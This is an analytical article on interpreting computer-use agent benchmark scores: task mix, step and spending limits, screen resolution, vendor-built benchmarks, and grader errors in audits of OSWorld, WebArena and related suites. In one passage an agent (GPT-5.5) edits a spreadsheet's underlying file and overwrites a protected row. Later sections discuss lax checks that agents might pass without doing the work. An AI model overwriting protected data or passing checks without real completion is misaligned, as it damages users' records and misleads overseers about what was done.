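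The paper's complex-task success rates don't fit 90 tasks attempted once each. Each rate would have to be a whole number divided by 90, such as 11.1% or 12.2%, and none of the fifteen reported rates (five agents at three screen sizes) is. All fifteen fit a whole number out of 67, allowing for a small rounding error in one of them. For example, 11.9% is 8 of 67 and 28.4% is 19 of 67. The human success rate on complex tasks, 61.2%, also fits, at 41 of 67. The simple-task rates match the stated 136 tasks.

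The most likely explanation is that 23 complex tasks were left out of the scoring, although the paper gives the total as 90. UiPath's web page about the benchmark doesn't settle this, because it gives the best agent's rate on complex tasks as 17.41% instead of 19.4%, and its rates taken together fit neither 90 tasks nor 67. The paper's 19.4% corresponds to an average of 13 successes in 67 tasks. Over all 90, the rate could be anywhere from 14.4%, if the agent would have failed every missing task, to 40.0%, if it would have completed them all. Even 40.0% is less than half the rate on simple tasks, so the agent does worse on complex tasks regardless of how it would have done on the missing ones.

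### Separating task mix from performance

UI-CUBE's two rates show how far the mix of tasks can move a score. Imagine two departments that use the same agent, the UiPath scaffold with GPT-5. In one of them 80% of the work resembles the simple tasks, and in the other only 20% does. Their expected success rates are

0.8 × 84.8% + 0.2 × 19.4% = 71.7%

0.2 × 84.8% + 0.8 × 19.4% = 32.5%.

The departments would report results 39 points apart with the same agent, the same kind of software and the same grading. (The doubt over the 23 missing tasks matters mainly to the department with mostly complex work, whose rate could lie anywhere between 28% and 49%.)

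In general, let w be the share of a benchmark's tasks that belong to a given type, and p the agent's success rate on that type. The overall score S is the sum of w × p over all types. For two scores A and B, the difference splits exactly into two parts:

S_A − S_B = Σ (w_A − w_B) × (p_A + p_B)/2 + Σ (p_A − p_B) × (w_A + w_B)/2.

The sum with (w_A − w_B) is the effect of task mix, and the sum with (p_A − p_B) is the effect of performance within each task type. Demographers use the same method, called Kitagawa decomposition, to compare death rates in countries with different age structures.

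The split is most useful when task mix and performance affect the score gap in opposite directions. Suppose one vendor tests Claude Computer Use 4.0, the weakest agent in the table, on a workload that is 80% simple, where it would score 55.3%. Another vendor tests the UiPath agent with GPT-5, the strongest, on a workload that is 20% simple, where it would score 32.5%. The weakest agent appears to lead by 22.8 points. According to the formula, task mix contributes +36.8 points and performance −14.0, so a buyer who chose by the headline score would get the worse agent for both kinds of work.

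To use the formula, a reader needs results by task type from both benchmarks, and the types must be defined the same way, which they often aren't. A "simple" UI-CUBE task takes a person about six steps, but Salesforce's researchers graded the difficulty of SCUBA's tasks by their own standards. When the categories don't match, a reader can still weight one benchmark's results by the share of each task type in their own work. This gives only a rough estimate, but it is a better guide than the published average.

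### How much office work each benchmark covers

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to check the common assumption that a benchmark confined to one platform covers less of working life than a general one. It maps 43 agent benchmarks, with 72,342 tasks in total, to the 1,016 occupations in the US labour market. The categories come from O*NET, a government database of what people in each occupation do.

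GPT-5 read each task description and assigned it to every job family and work activity that applied. To save money, the team sampled the larger benchmarks, drawing tasks until further ones added almost no new categories. Two people checked 90 of the assignments, and agreement was around 90%. A benchmark's coverage is the share of categories that contain at least one of its tasks.

| Benchmark | Kind | Job families | Work activities |
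|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | general | 39.1% (9 of 23) | 43.9% (18 of 41) |
| OSWorld | general | 30.4% (7 of 23) | 46.3% (19 of 41) |
| CRMArena | specialised (Salesforce) | 30.4% (7 of 23) | 22.0% (9 of 41) |
| WorkArena | specialised (ServiceNow) | 26.1% (6 of 23) | 22.0% (9 of 41) |

The counts in brackets are calculated from the percentages. CRMArena, a set of information-retrieval tasks on Salesforce data, covers as many job families as OSWorld, and WorkArena covers one fewer. Companies use these platforms in many departments, so a single product can involve sales, administration and finance. OfficeBench, which covers only office automation, matches WebArena on both measures.

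The difference is much larger for work activities, which are common to many occupations, such as getting information or analysing data. On this measure, the two general benchmarks, OSWorld and WebArena, cover about twice as much as the two single-platform suites, CRMArena and WorkArena. An agent's CRMArena score may therefore be relevant to many jobs but reflect only a small part of each one.

Coverage is a flawed measure because a single trivial task is enough for a category to count as covered. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a task can be relevant to a job without representing it well. Some of their totals also differ from the published ones (they count 418 tasks in OSWorld, which has 369), so a difference of one category shouldn't be given much weight.

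Some employers, such as law firms, would learn little about their own work from either kind of benchmark. Across all 43 benchmarks, the tasks are concentrated in computing and mathematical jobs, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Wang and colleagues classify 88% of management work and 70% of legal work as digital, but only 1.4% of the benchmark tasks involve management and 0.3% involve legal work.

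### Why longer tasks fail more often

A simple calculation shows how task length alone could open a wide gap. Suppose that a task needs N steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is p^N. An agent that is right 99% of the time would complete

0.99^30 = 74% of 30-step tasks

0.99^318 = 4% of 318-step tasks.

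Those are the average lengths of Claude Opus 4.7's runs on OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0. The predicted gap of 70 points is close to the 63-point gap between Claude Opus 4.8's actual scores, which makes the calculation look more trustworthy than it is. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats p^N as only a baseline, because agents can recover from errors and one error affects the chance of the next.

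*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects in 2,518 recorded runs, using human judgements of where each run first went wrong and labels for every step in the software and terminal runs. In terminal tasks, where agents type commands instead of using a screen and mouse, a step was wrong 5.3% of the time after a correct step and 58.1% of the time after a wrong one. Errors therefore cluster, often because the agent builds on a false belief it formed earlier.

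When errors cluster, long tasks can be easier to complete than the simple formula predicts. At the rates for terminal tasks, which average roughly 33 steps, about 11% of all steps would be wrong in the long run. If errors were independent, only 2% of 33-step runs would contain no mistake. If each step depends only on the one before it, 17% would. The overall error rate is the same in both cases, but clustering puts the mistakes in fewer runs.

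Recovering from mistakes raises the success rate further. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the cases where they had made a mistake. The rate was 72% in software engineering and 19% in terminal work. The researchers attribute this difference to feedback, since an agent can learn from a failing software test that something is wrong and from a passing one that the repair worked. Recovery rates in business software could be high or low, depending on the feedback. An agent can correct itself when a form rejects an empty field, but it gets no warning when the form accepts the wrong cost centre.

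*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* uses a small probability model to show how much recovery matters. After an error, each further step repairs the damage with probability r, makes it permanent with probability b, or leaves things as they are. The chance of an eventual repair is therefore r / (r + b). If b is 5%, an agent with r at 5% eventually repairs half its errors, and one with r at 45% repairs 90%. Current agents put little effort into fixing errors, with recovery and repair together making up less than 7% of each model's activity in *OSWORLD 2.0*.

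*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested the independence assumption with agents that worked through programming interfaces rather than screens, first on single subtasks and then on chains of up to 20. GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of the single subtasks. If errors were independent, it would complete about 35% of 20-subtask chains, but it completed 72.7%. Part of the difference comes from the grading, which doesn't check every intermediate step in a chain. The rest probably arises because an agent that understands the early part of a job tends to understand the later part too. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, similarly describes independent errors as a useful null model that evidence has not confirmed.

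Longer tasks do not necessarily cause a large drop in scores. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) chains together an average of 9.2 dependent subgoals per task and uses 3.45 applications per task, compared with 1.34 in OSWorld. Claude Opus 5 scored 83.4% on OSWorld and 75.7% on OSWorld-Pro, a drop of 7.7 points. The two benchmarks may count partial progress differently, but the result is a reason not to attribute all of a large gap to length. What the steps involve and whether the agent can notice a mistake may matter more.

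### When the benchmark maker sells the product

UiPath's agent came first on UiPath's benchmark, and the paper's six authors all work for the company, so readers are right to be wary. The results table shows that much of the lead came from the planning model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as its planner, the UiPath agent scored 68.6% on simple tasks, between the agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Replacing the planner with GPT-5 added 16 points on simple tasks and 7.5 on complex ones. The winning entry therefore had a stronger planning model than some of its rivals. Testing GPT-5 in a plain scaffold would have shown how much UiPath's engineering contributed.

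In the company's favour, the paper names the planner for every entry, and UiPath has put the benchmark's code online. The results are also not good publicity for UiPath, since its best agent failed about four in five complex tasks. Cristescu and colleagues conclude that companies should break complex work into workflows of simpler steps. That may be good advice, but UiPath sells this kind of automation.

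Vendors have advantages as test makers. Salesforce could find and interview the people who use its product, and its researchers know which settings and records to query to confirm that a change took effect. An outsider who works from screenshots could easily miss a field that the agent left empty on another page. But a vendor may choose tasks that its software makes easy or that its own agent has already learned to do.

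General benchmarks also involve commercial interests. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Alibaba and Simular have all published scores for their own systems on some version of OSWorld, and each could choose which settings to use and which results to announce. XLANG Lab's central runs on OSWorld-Verified partly limit those choices. A self-reported score on a general benchmark may deserve less trust than a score on a vendor-built test that outsiders can repeat.

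APIFlow-Bench comes close to that standard, although Postman, which built it, sells tools for working with programming interfaces. Wan and colleagues published all the answer keys and 44,362 complete records of agents' runs. They also disclosed that models from a single developer wrote the tasks, tested whether they were solvable and repaired the faulty ones, and that models from the same family appeared in the ranking. They did not run a control with another developer's models, so they could not rule out an advantage for that family, but they noted that the top-scoring model came from a different one. They also reported results with and without the 18 groups of chain attempts that no model had passed.

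Most benchmark makers could publish the same kind of information at little cost. To judge whether a score is independent, a reader needs to know:

- who wrote and selected the tasks, who employs them, and whether that employer sells the software under test or an agent in the ranking
- where the candidate tasks came from, how many the makers discarded, and which models' failures they used as a filter
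- whether the vendor's developers saw the tasks, or close copies, before their agent took the test
- which model, step limit and tools each agent had, with at least one comparison that gives the same model to the vendor's scaffold and a neutral one
- the number of tasks attempted and completed for each task type, as whole numbers, which would have cleared up the question of UI-CUBE's 67 tasks at once
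- the task files, graders and run records, or an outside tester's results if the tasks have to stay private.

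## Checking the tools and settings each agent was given

Two results on identical tasks can still be hard to compare, because one agent may have had better tools or more time. A published score reflects the model, its scaffold and its settings together. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, for example, has two scores on OSWorld-Verified. Steel.dev lists 85.4%, which Anthropic obtained with a revised scaffold, as replacing an earlier 79.6%. This 5.8-point difference is larger than the official gap between Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 on the same benchmark.

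Good records show the settings beside the score. Yutori's copy of the OSWorld-Verified results has columns for the step limit, the number of runs, and whether the agent had page data, code or several attempts. Epoch AI's page on *OSWORLD 2.0* lets readers export each run's reasoning and tool settings, step limit and estimated cost. When a record leaves out a setting, tests that changed only that setting can suggest how much it might matter.

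### Screenshots or page data

SCUBA's main results come from agents that saw only screenshots. Dai and colleagues also tested agents that received a browser screenshot with numbered boxes around the buttons and fields, plus a text list of the same elements from the page's code. These agents pressed a button by giving its number instead of its position on the screen.

Claude Sonnet 4 completed 81 of the 300 tasks (27.0%) from screenshots and 104 (34.7%) with page data. Page data helped, for example, when Claude had to move the item "Case" into a list by pressing an arrow button labelled "Add". Working from the screenshot, it clicked the word "Add" instead of the arrow, and nothing happened. Because its history still contained the click, it then moved on as if the item were in the list. With page data, it chose element 121, the correct button.

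Page data may not account for all 7.7 points. The scaffold for the page-data agents also prompted them to check whether their last action had worked, which could have caught the missed click. More importantly, Dai and colleagues had rewritten the page reader for Salesforce. The standard version missed some elements, including that "Add" button, which made many tasks impossible. They report that scores would have been significantly worse without the changes but don't give a figure. A company that uses the standard page reader on its own Salesforce pages shouldn't expect 34.7%, and might do better with screenshots.

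Some software offers no useful page data. The web version of Excel, for example, draws much of its interface as a single picture, so an agent can't read the cells from the page's code. Artificial Analysis therefore had its agents work from screenshots.

### Clicks only or code as well

Code can replace much or all of the clicking in nearly half of OSWorld's tasks, according to the Epoch AI review discussed earlier. In one task, the agent must use the command line to force a frozen word processor to quit. In another, it must fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it, which a short Python script can do. Epoch AI notes that models with code tools score considerably higher on the official leaderboard than agents that only use the screen.

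An agent can still use code when its scaffold has no code tools. An OSWorld machine has a terminal and an internet connection, and the agent can open the terminal with mouse and keyboard. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install two Python packages this way before it built a table of contacts. A "No" under "Coding action" in Yutori's table therefore means that the scaffold had no separate code tool, though the agent may still have written code.

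In *OSWORLD 2.0*, every model worked from screenshots, but their methods differed greatly. According to labels assigned by an AI annotator and checked by people, GPT-5.5 made meaningful use of code, files or internal application data in 103 of 108 workflows and used the screen as a human would in only 29. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 82 and 87. (One run can count in both categories.) GPT-5.5's approach is efficient but can cause errors. In a purchase-order workflow, it edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. An organisation that confines its agent to a browser should be cautious about GPT-5.5's score, because much of it depends on methods the agent could not use there.

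To compare code with a browser, Artificial Analysis gave the models the same 52 office tasks and files but replaced the browser with three tools, for running code, viewing an image and finishing the task. GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 had each scored 98% in the browser, and with code the top models scored 2 to 3 points higher. Code made a much larger difference to cost, which fell from $0.17 to $0.087 per attempt for Terra and from $2.90 to $0.94 for Opus.

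This test could show a gain of only about 2 or 3 points, since an agent at 98% has almost no room to improve. Code's advantage could be larger on harder work. The test may also be slightly unfair to code, because some briefs name actions in the Office interface, such as Cut (Ctrl+X), and Artificial Analysis left those instructions unchanged. The cost advantage did grow on a separate set of 25 long banking tasks, where code cost about 80% less than the browser for Terra and about 90% less for GPT-6 Luna.

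### Screen resolution

UI-CUBE is unusual in running every task at three screen sizes. The table gives the success rates that Cristescu and colleagues report for UI-CUBE's simple tasks.

| Agent | 1024×768 | 1920×1080 | 4K |
|---|---|---|---|
| UiPath agent with GPT-5 | 94.1% | 91.2% | 69.1% |
| OpenAI's computer-use preview | 91.2% | 84.6% | 35.3% |
| UiPath agent with GPT-5 mini | 90.4% | 89.0% | 51.5% |
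| Claude Computer Use 4.0 | 89.0% | 73.5% | 37.5% |
| UiPath agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.6% | 82.4% | 39.0% |

Claude's average of 66.7%, given earlier, includes scores that fell from 89.0% to 37.5% as screen resolution rose. A 4K screen has more than ten times as many pixels as a 1024×768 one, so a button with the same pixel dimensions fills less than a tenth as much of the screen. Cristescu and colleagues found that agents misjudged the positions of buttons and fields more often at higher resolutions. Those errors probably don't explain the whole fall, because the three UiPath entries share the component that turns a planned action into a screen position, yet they lost between 25 and 46 points depending on the planning model.

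The UiPath agent's lead also depends on screen resolution. With GPT-5, it leads OpenAI's agent by 2.9 points on the smallest screen and by 33.8 points at 4K. A company that runs its agents on a small virtual screen would see little of the 14.5-point average lead.

A larger screen can also help. On complex tasks, four of the five agents did best at 1920×1080, and Claude did equally well there and at 1024×768. The UiPath agent with GPT-5 scored 17.9% on the smallest screen, 28.4% at 1920×1080 and 11.9% at 4K. The rise may be because agents scroll less when they can see more of a table at once. If the scored set had 67 tasks, as seems likely from the percentages, the rise is only seven tasks. OSWorld and SCUBA use 1920×1080, so UI-CUBE's results at that resolution are better to compare with theirs than its averages are.

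It is unclear whether the newest models still do badly at 4K. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and three other recent models lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving on Artificial Analysis's office tasks, so they have evidently become much better at clicking the right spot. But they still sometimes misread the screen, and good results on one set of browser tasks don't guarantee good results on a 4K display. A company can usually set the resolution of its agent's virtual machine to match the benchmark.

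### Step, time and spending limits

The next table shows how much the step limit affects scores on Snorkel AI's leaderboard for *OSWORLD 2.0*. Each cell gives the share of workflows completed in full, followed by the partial score.

| Model | 150 steps | 300 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% / 46.7% | 13.0% / 49.5% | 13.0% / 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.6% / 20.3% | 13.0% / 39.8% | 13.9% / 49.1% |
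| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.6% / 20.0% | 6.5% / 35.8% | 8.3% / 41.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1.9% / 7.1% | 4.6% / 14.4% | 4.6% / 22.1% |
| MiniMax M3 | 1.9% / 8.2% | 3.7% / 16.6% | 4.6% / 22.3% |

GPT-5.5 looks far better than Claude Opus 4.7 at 150 steps, where it completed 14 workflows and Opus completed five. At 500 steps, Opus completed 15 and GPT-5.5 completed 14.

Much of this comes from what counts as a step. GPT-5.5 always batches its actions, so it can send several tool calls in one step. It averaged about 150 calls in 95 steps. The Opus runs in the table allowed one call per step and averaged 318 steps under the longest limit, so a limit of 150 would have cut many of them short. When Opus could also batch its actions, it completed 18.2% of the workflows at 500 steps instead of 13.9%. Two agents with the same step limit may therefore have been able to make very different numbers of tool calls.

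Even 500 steps were too few for some of the unbatched runs. The annotations in *OSWORLD 2.0* indicate that a lack of steps or time substantially limited 26 of Claude Opus 4.7's 108 runs but only one of GPT-5.5's, so a longer limit would probably not help GPT-5.5.

The step limit also matters on shorter tasks. On OSWorld-MCP, a variant of OSWorld with ready-made tools, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 35.3% with 15 steps and 43.3% with 50. Agent-S2.5 rose from 42.1% to 49.5%, while the older model Qwen2.5-VL fell slightly, from 15.8% to 14.8%.

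A spending cap can have the same effect as a step limit. Dai and colleagues ran their page-data agents, with demonstrations, under a cap of $0.50 per task. GPT-5 completed 47.7% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 23.8%. Without the cap, GPT-5 completed 53.8% and Claude completed 46.2%. Claude's uncapped runs cost $1.19 on average, so the cap stopped many of them early and widened GPT-5's lead from 8 percentage points to 24. Time limits are also worth checking, but they don't always matter. SCUBA allowed 90 minutes per task, and Claude's screenshot runs took 8 minutes on average.

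Reasoning effort, a related setting, controls how much a model thinks before it acts. Claude Opus 5's two results given earlier, 31.4% and 44.3%, were at maximum effort. At low effort, Snorkel AI lists 18.8% and 22.3%, so the higher low-effort result is still about 9 points below the lower maximum-effort one. Vendors tend to publish results at maximum effort, which a company may not want to pay for every day.

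### Number of attempts

Some systems try a task several times and submit the attempt that looks best. Cristescu and colleagues cite scores for a scaffold called Agent S3, which reached 62.6% on OSWorld with one attempt and 69.9% with the best of ten. Anthropic instead averaged five runs for Claude Mythos Preview, which makes a score steadier but doesn't tend to raise it.

If an agent succeeds with probability p on every task, its attempts are independent, and it always recognises a success, then k attempts give a success rate of

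1 − (1 − p)^k.

For Agent S3, with p = 0.626 and k = 10, the formula gives a success rate above 99.9%. The actual rate rose only 7.3 points, to 69.9%, because agents tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly and can't always identify which attempt worked.

A benchmark can start each attempt from a fresh copy of the machine, but repeated attempts are often impossible in real work. For example, an agent that has already submitted an expense claim can't submit nine more and keep only the best. The single-attempt score is therefore the right one to compare for work that changes live records.

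### Instructions and demonstrations

Claude Sonnet 4's score on SCUBA when working from screenshots rose from 27.0% to 47.7% after Dai and colleagues gave it demonstrations. They had GPT-5 turn each recording of a person completing a task into a short written plan. The plan for creating a support queue, for example, lists the menus to open, the fields to fill in and the members to add. Each agent received two plans from the same task template. For some tasks, one of the plans described that exact task, while for the rest, both described similar tasks with different names and values.

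The rise of 20.7 points overstates how much the demonstrations helped, because the two scores seem to come from different sets of tasks. The first score is 81 of 300 tasks, while the results with demonstrations fit a set of about 260. For example, OpenAI's agent scored 28.85%, which matches 75 of 260 tasks but no whole number of tasks out of 300. Claude's 47.7% would be 124 of 260.

Claude's starting score on those 260 tasks can be calculated from an appendix to the paper, which gives a relative improvement of 60.00% where one plan matched the task exactly and 44.44% where both plans were only similar. The only whole numbers that fit these percentages and the total of 124 successes are a rise from 45 to 72 in the first group and from 36 to 52 in the second. Claude had therefore completed 81 of the 260 tasks (31.2%) without help, and demonstrations added 16.5 points. The other 4.2 points of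 the apparent rise come from 40 missing tasks, all of which Claude had failed in the first test.

An improvement of 16.5 points is still large, and it doesn't come only from copying, since Claude also improved when it had no exact plan. But other agents benefited much less. By the same calculation, Agent-S2.5 with GPT-5 went from 103 successes to 105. It did better with similar plans (from 38 to 49) but, oddly, worse with exact ones (from 65 to 56). OpenCUA-7B went from two successes to 14.

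For a company with good written procedures, the score with demonstrations may be the more realistic one. But these plans were unusually helpful because they came from people who had just completed the same task or a close variant, so an ordinary manual would probably help less. Even SCUBA's "zero-shot" agents had some help, because Dai and colleagues had modified OSWorld's agent code, including the system prompts, to handle Salesforce tasks better.

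### Comparing two published scores

Claude Sonnet 4 scored 43.3% on OSWorld-MCP and 27.0% on SCUBA, both with a limit of 50 steps. This comparison is closer than one using the 15-step score given earlier, but other settings still differ or are unknown. In the table, "not listed" means the OSWorld-MCP leaderboard has no column for the setting.

| Setting | OSWorld-MCP (43.3%) | SCUBA (27.0%) | Likely effect on the gap |
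|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | screen actions and ready-made tools | mouse and keyboard only | probably widens it |
| Page data | not listed | none | unknown |
| Step limit | 50 | 50 | none |
| Time limit | not listed | 90 minutes | probably small |
| Resolution | not listed | 1920×1080, following OSWorld | probably small |
| Attempts | not listed | apparently one | unknown |
| Prompt | not listed | adapted for Salesforce tasks | probably narrows it |
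| Demonstrations | not listed | none | unknown |

The gap between the two scores is 16.3 points. Within SCUBA, switching the same model from screenshots to adapted page data raised its score by 7.7 points, and demonstrations added 16.5. Differences in tools and help could therefore account for much of the gap, so it doesn't show that Salesforce work is 16 points harder for Claude than ordinary desktop work. The SCUBA score shows only that Claude Sonnet 4 failed nearly three-quarters of these Salesforce tasks when it had screenshots, 50 steps and no demonstrations.

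OpenCUA-7B is a clearer case because it worked from screenshots with 50 steps on both OSWorld-Verified and SCUBA. Demonstrations raised its SCUBA score only to 5.4%, still almost 23 points below its OSWorld-Verified score. Settings are unlikely to explain a gap that large, so a buyer could reasonably conclude that most of this model's desktop skill did not carry over to Salesforce.

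## Checking how success was scored

Two tests with the same tasks and settings can still give different scores because one grader passes work that the other would fail. A grader that rejects completed tasks makes the score too low, and one that accepts unfinished or incorrect work makes it too high. The type of grader largely determines which mistake is more common.

### What each type of grader gets wrong

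OSWorld's scripts check the final state of the computer, and they can reject a correct result that their author didn't foresee. XLANG Lab once marked a VS Code task as impossible because the program's built-in options couldn't customise the background as requested, but models found an extension that could. The instructions for another task, joining two data files, didn't specify how to treat the header rows, so the lab had to allow for every valid way of joining them. A state check can also accept bad work if the script doesn't test for the fault.

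Many WebArena tasks rely on answer matching, which compares the agent's written answer with a reference. Strict matching rejects a correct answer in the wrong format, while loose matching, which only searches for the reference text, can accept a wrong answer that contains it.

WorkArena and SCUBA score success by querying the database behind the software. For a laptop order, the query checks the model and quantity, and the agent's wording and route don't affect the score. But a query for the expected order may not reveal that the agent also placed a second one.

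Some benchmarks use an AI model to judge success by reading the agent's answer or looking through its screenshots. The model can recognise a correct answer in unexpected wording, but it can also accept a wrong one. Cristescu and colleagues cite a WebArena judge that accepted "45 + 8 minutes" when the right answer was 63 minutes.

Checkpoint lists divide a task into items that earn points separately. *OSWORLD 2.0* averages about 27 checkpoints per workflow. Scripts check most of them, while model judges account for 11.5% of the total score and no more than half of the score on any one workflow. A list can leave out a requirement. If a task asks for the shortest walking route and the checkpoints cover only the places along the way, an agent could get full marks for a driving route. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that checklists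 written by a model often contain requirements that the task never stated, and that one early mistake can make an agent lose points on several later items.

Readers can't always tell from a benchmark's name which grader a developer used. *Surfer 2* (2025), which introduces a computer-use agent, describes a WebArena evaluation that can combine checks of the final web address and page content with a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges. A developer who used string matching could get a different score for the same runs.

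### An audit of 150 recorded failures

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 runs that graders had marked as failures. The runs came from public records of five benchmarks: OSWorld, WebArena, WorkArena, VisualWebArena (whose tasks also require the agent to understand images) and AssistantBench (which asks questions about the live web).

GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model each reviewed the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots for every run. Without seeing the other's labels, each model labelled the run as a genuine failure, a success that the grader had rejected, a broken task or an unclear case, and gave a cause for each genuine failure. Two groups of people then independently labelled 104 of the runs, including all 74 on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or the cause and 30 on which they had agreed. Dong and colleagues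 used the human label where the two groups agreed and a majority vote where they didn't. For the 46 runs that no person reviewed, they kept the label the two models had agreed on.

In the results table, "Wrong" combines rejected successes and broken tasks. The paper gives the 95% range for the total, and the other ranges are calculated from the counts in the same way.

| Benchmark | Failures audited | Rejected successes | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong | 95% range |
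|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% | 10–29% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% | 10–42% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% | 5–32% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% | 0–14% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% | 10–42% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% | 10–22% |

The causes of unreliable scores differ by benchmark. WebArena's answer matching rejected an agent's correct list of five book recommendations. OSWorld's scoring scripts failed to recognize some valid alternative solutions, and one task required the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery. On AssistantBench, some search engines didn't work and CAPTCHAs blocked agents.

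WorkArena's grader made no errors in 24 runs, as one would expect of database checks, but that is too few runs to show that it never makes mistakes. The evidence that WebArena's grader makes more errors is somewhat stronger. If both benchmarks had the same error rate, all five wrong verdicts would fall on WebArena only about 2% of the time.

The overall error rate also depends on who labels the runs. On the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, which included all the difficult cases, Claude considered 7.7% of the verdicts wrong, while one human group considered 20.2% wrong. Without screenshots, GPT-5.5 found only 8 of the successful runs that the grader had rejected, instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10. A grader's mistakes are therefore harder to find when a benchmark publishes only action logs.

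Dong and colleagues audited only failures, so their study doesn't estimate how often graders accept bad work. The true scores could therefore be higher or lower than the published ones.

### Correcting a score for rejected work

Suppose an agent has a reported success rate s, and a share w of its recorded failures is wrong. If all of those should have counted as successes, the corrected rate is

s + w(1 − s).

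With the OSWorld rate of 17.5%, a reported 80% and a reported 20% become

0.80 + 0.175 × 0.20 = 83.5%

0.20 + 0.175 × 0.80 = 34.0%.

The lower score gains far more because it has more failures to correct, but the gap shrinks only from 60 points to 49.5. Even if only the lower-scoring benchmark's grader made mistakes, three-quarters of its recorded failures would have to be successes to close the gap. No benchmark in the audit comes near that rate, so rejected successes can't explain the whole 60-point gap.

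The corrected 34% is probably too high. It counts broken tasks as successes, although the agent might have failed them anyway. It also uses the same share of wrongly scored failures for weak and strong agents. That share should be larger for strong agents, because they do more good work that a grader can reject by mistake.

In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) had people re-grade two agents' runs on OSWorld-Verified, which scripts had already graded. They attribute the mismatch between scripts and people to scripts that reject good work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.9% under the scripts. The paper's accuracy figures imply that people accepted about 34 more of its runs, or about a fifth of its failures, which would raise its score to about 65%. The scripts passed 81 of 361 runs by UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a much weaker model. The same calculation implies that people accepted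 between 102 and 111, depending on which row of figures is used, although every row should give the same total. By that estimate, the scripts wrongly rejected only 8–11% of the runs they failed.

A smaller gap can depend heavily on the grader. GPT-4o's scores of 42.7% on WorkArena and 23.5% on WebArena, given earlier, are 19.2 points apart. If 21.7% of the WebArena failures were actually successes and the WorkArena failures were all scored correctly, the WebArena score would rise to 40.1% and the gap would shrink to 2.6 points.

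A larger review suggests a smaller correction. Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, had people check every failure by GPT-5.5 on 165 WebArena tasks, under four combinations of step limit and written guidance. In each setting, they found that 9 to 14 of the runs marked as failures (8–11%) were successes. If the same share of GPT-4o's failures were successes, its WebArena score would be 29–32%, and grading errors would account for between a third and just under half of the gap.

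Grading mistakes can also distort a comparison within one benchmark. Without written guidance, GPT-5.5 passed 49 tasks with a 15-step limit but only 43 with a 25-step limit, so the extra steps appeared to hurt performance. After the human review, the totals were 58 and 57, which means that most of the apparent drop came from the grader's mistakes.

### When graders accept bad work

Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of OSWorld tasks have serious errors, which it considers normal for an AI benchmark. In one task, the user asks the agent to "zoom out a little bit" because the spreadsheet cells are too big. The sheet starts at 260% zoom, and the scoring script checks only that the zoom level has gone down, so an agent would pass even if it zoomed out to an unreadable 10%.

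The same review also found errors that lower scores. A request for rental cars "from the 10th to the 11th" gives no time of day, but the script requires noon on both days. In a task about filling gaps in a table and calculating a price, Epoch AI got 25.27, while the answer key has 24.93. Because the 10% estimate combines errors that raise scores with errors that lower them, readers can't correct a score by adding or subtracting 10%.

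Flawed tasks make very high scores harder to interpret. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) reports 93.5% on OSWorld-Verified for a scaffold running Claude Opus 5, or 337.71 points out of 361. The agent lost only about 23 points, but a 10% error rate would affect about 36 tasks. XLANG Lab may have repaired some of those tasks since the review. If not, the agent must have earned points on some of them, either because the check was lax or because the agent guessed what a strict check required. Its lead over the previous best system is about 12 tasks, so a few flawed ones could change the margin noticeably.

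Lax checks can survive careful review. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks that developers kept after screening a larger pool for faulty tests. A year later, 26 of the 500 still had tests that accepted wrong fixes.

Zhang and colleagues look for such faults by giving graders attempts with a known outcome. For tasks in a command-line environment, the grader should pass the reference solution and fail an untouched starting state, a half-finished solution, and a finished solution with one corrupted file. Published results from tests like these are much better evidence than a general assurance that someone reviewed the scripts.

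Model judges can be far more lenient than scripts. Rosset and colleagues, who work at Microsoft Research and the browser company Browserbase, compared judges with human labels. The judge from the WebVoyager benchmark accepted at least 45% of the runs that people considered failures, and WebJudge, a later design, accepted at least 22%. The team's own judge accepted 1–8%. If a judge accepts a share f of failed runs and makes no other mistakes, an agent with a true success rate a gets a reported rate of

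a + f(1 − a).

An agent that really completes 20% of its tasks would score 56% with the first judge and 38% with the second. This inflation is much larger than the amount by which the strict scripts lowered scores, and it can happen without any agent deliberately exploiting the grader.

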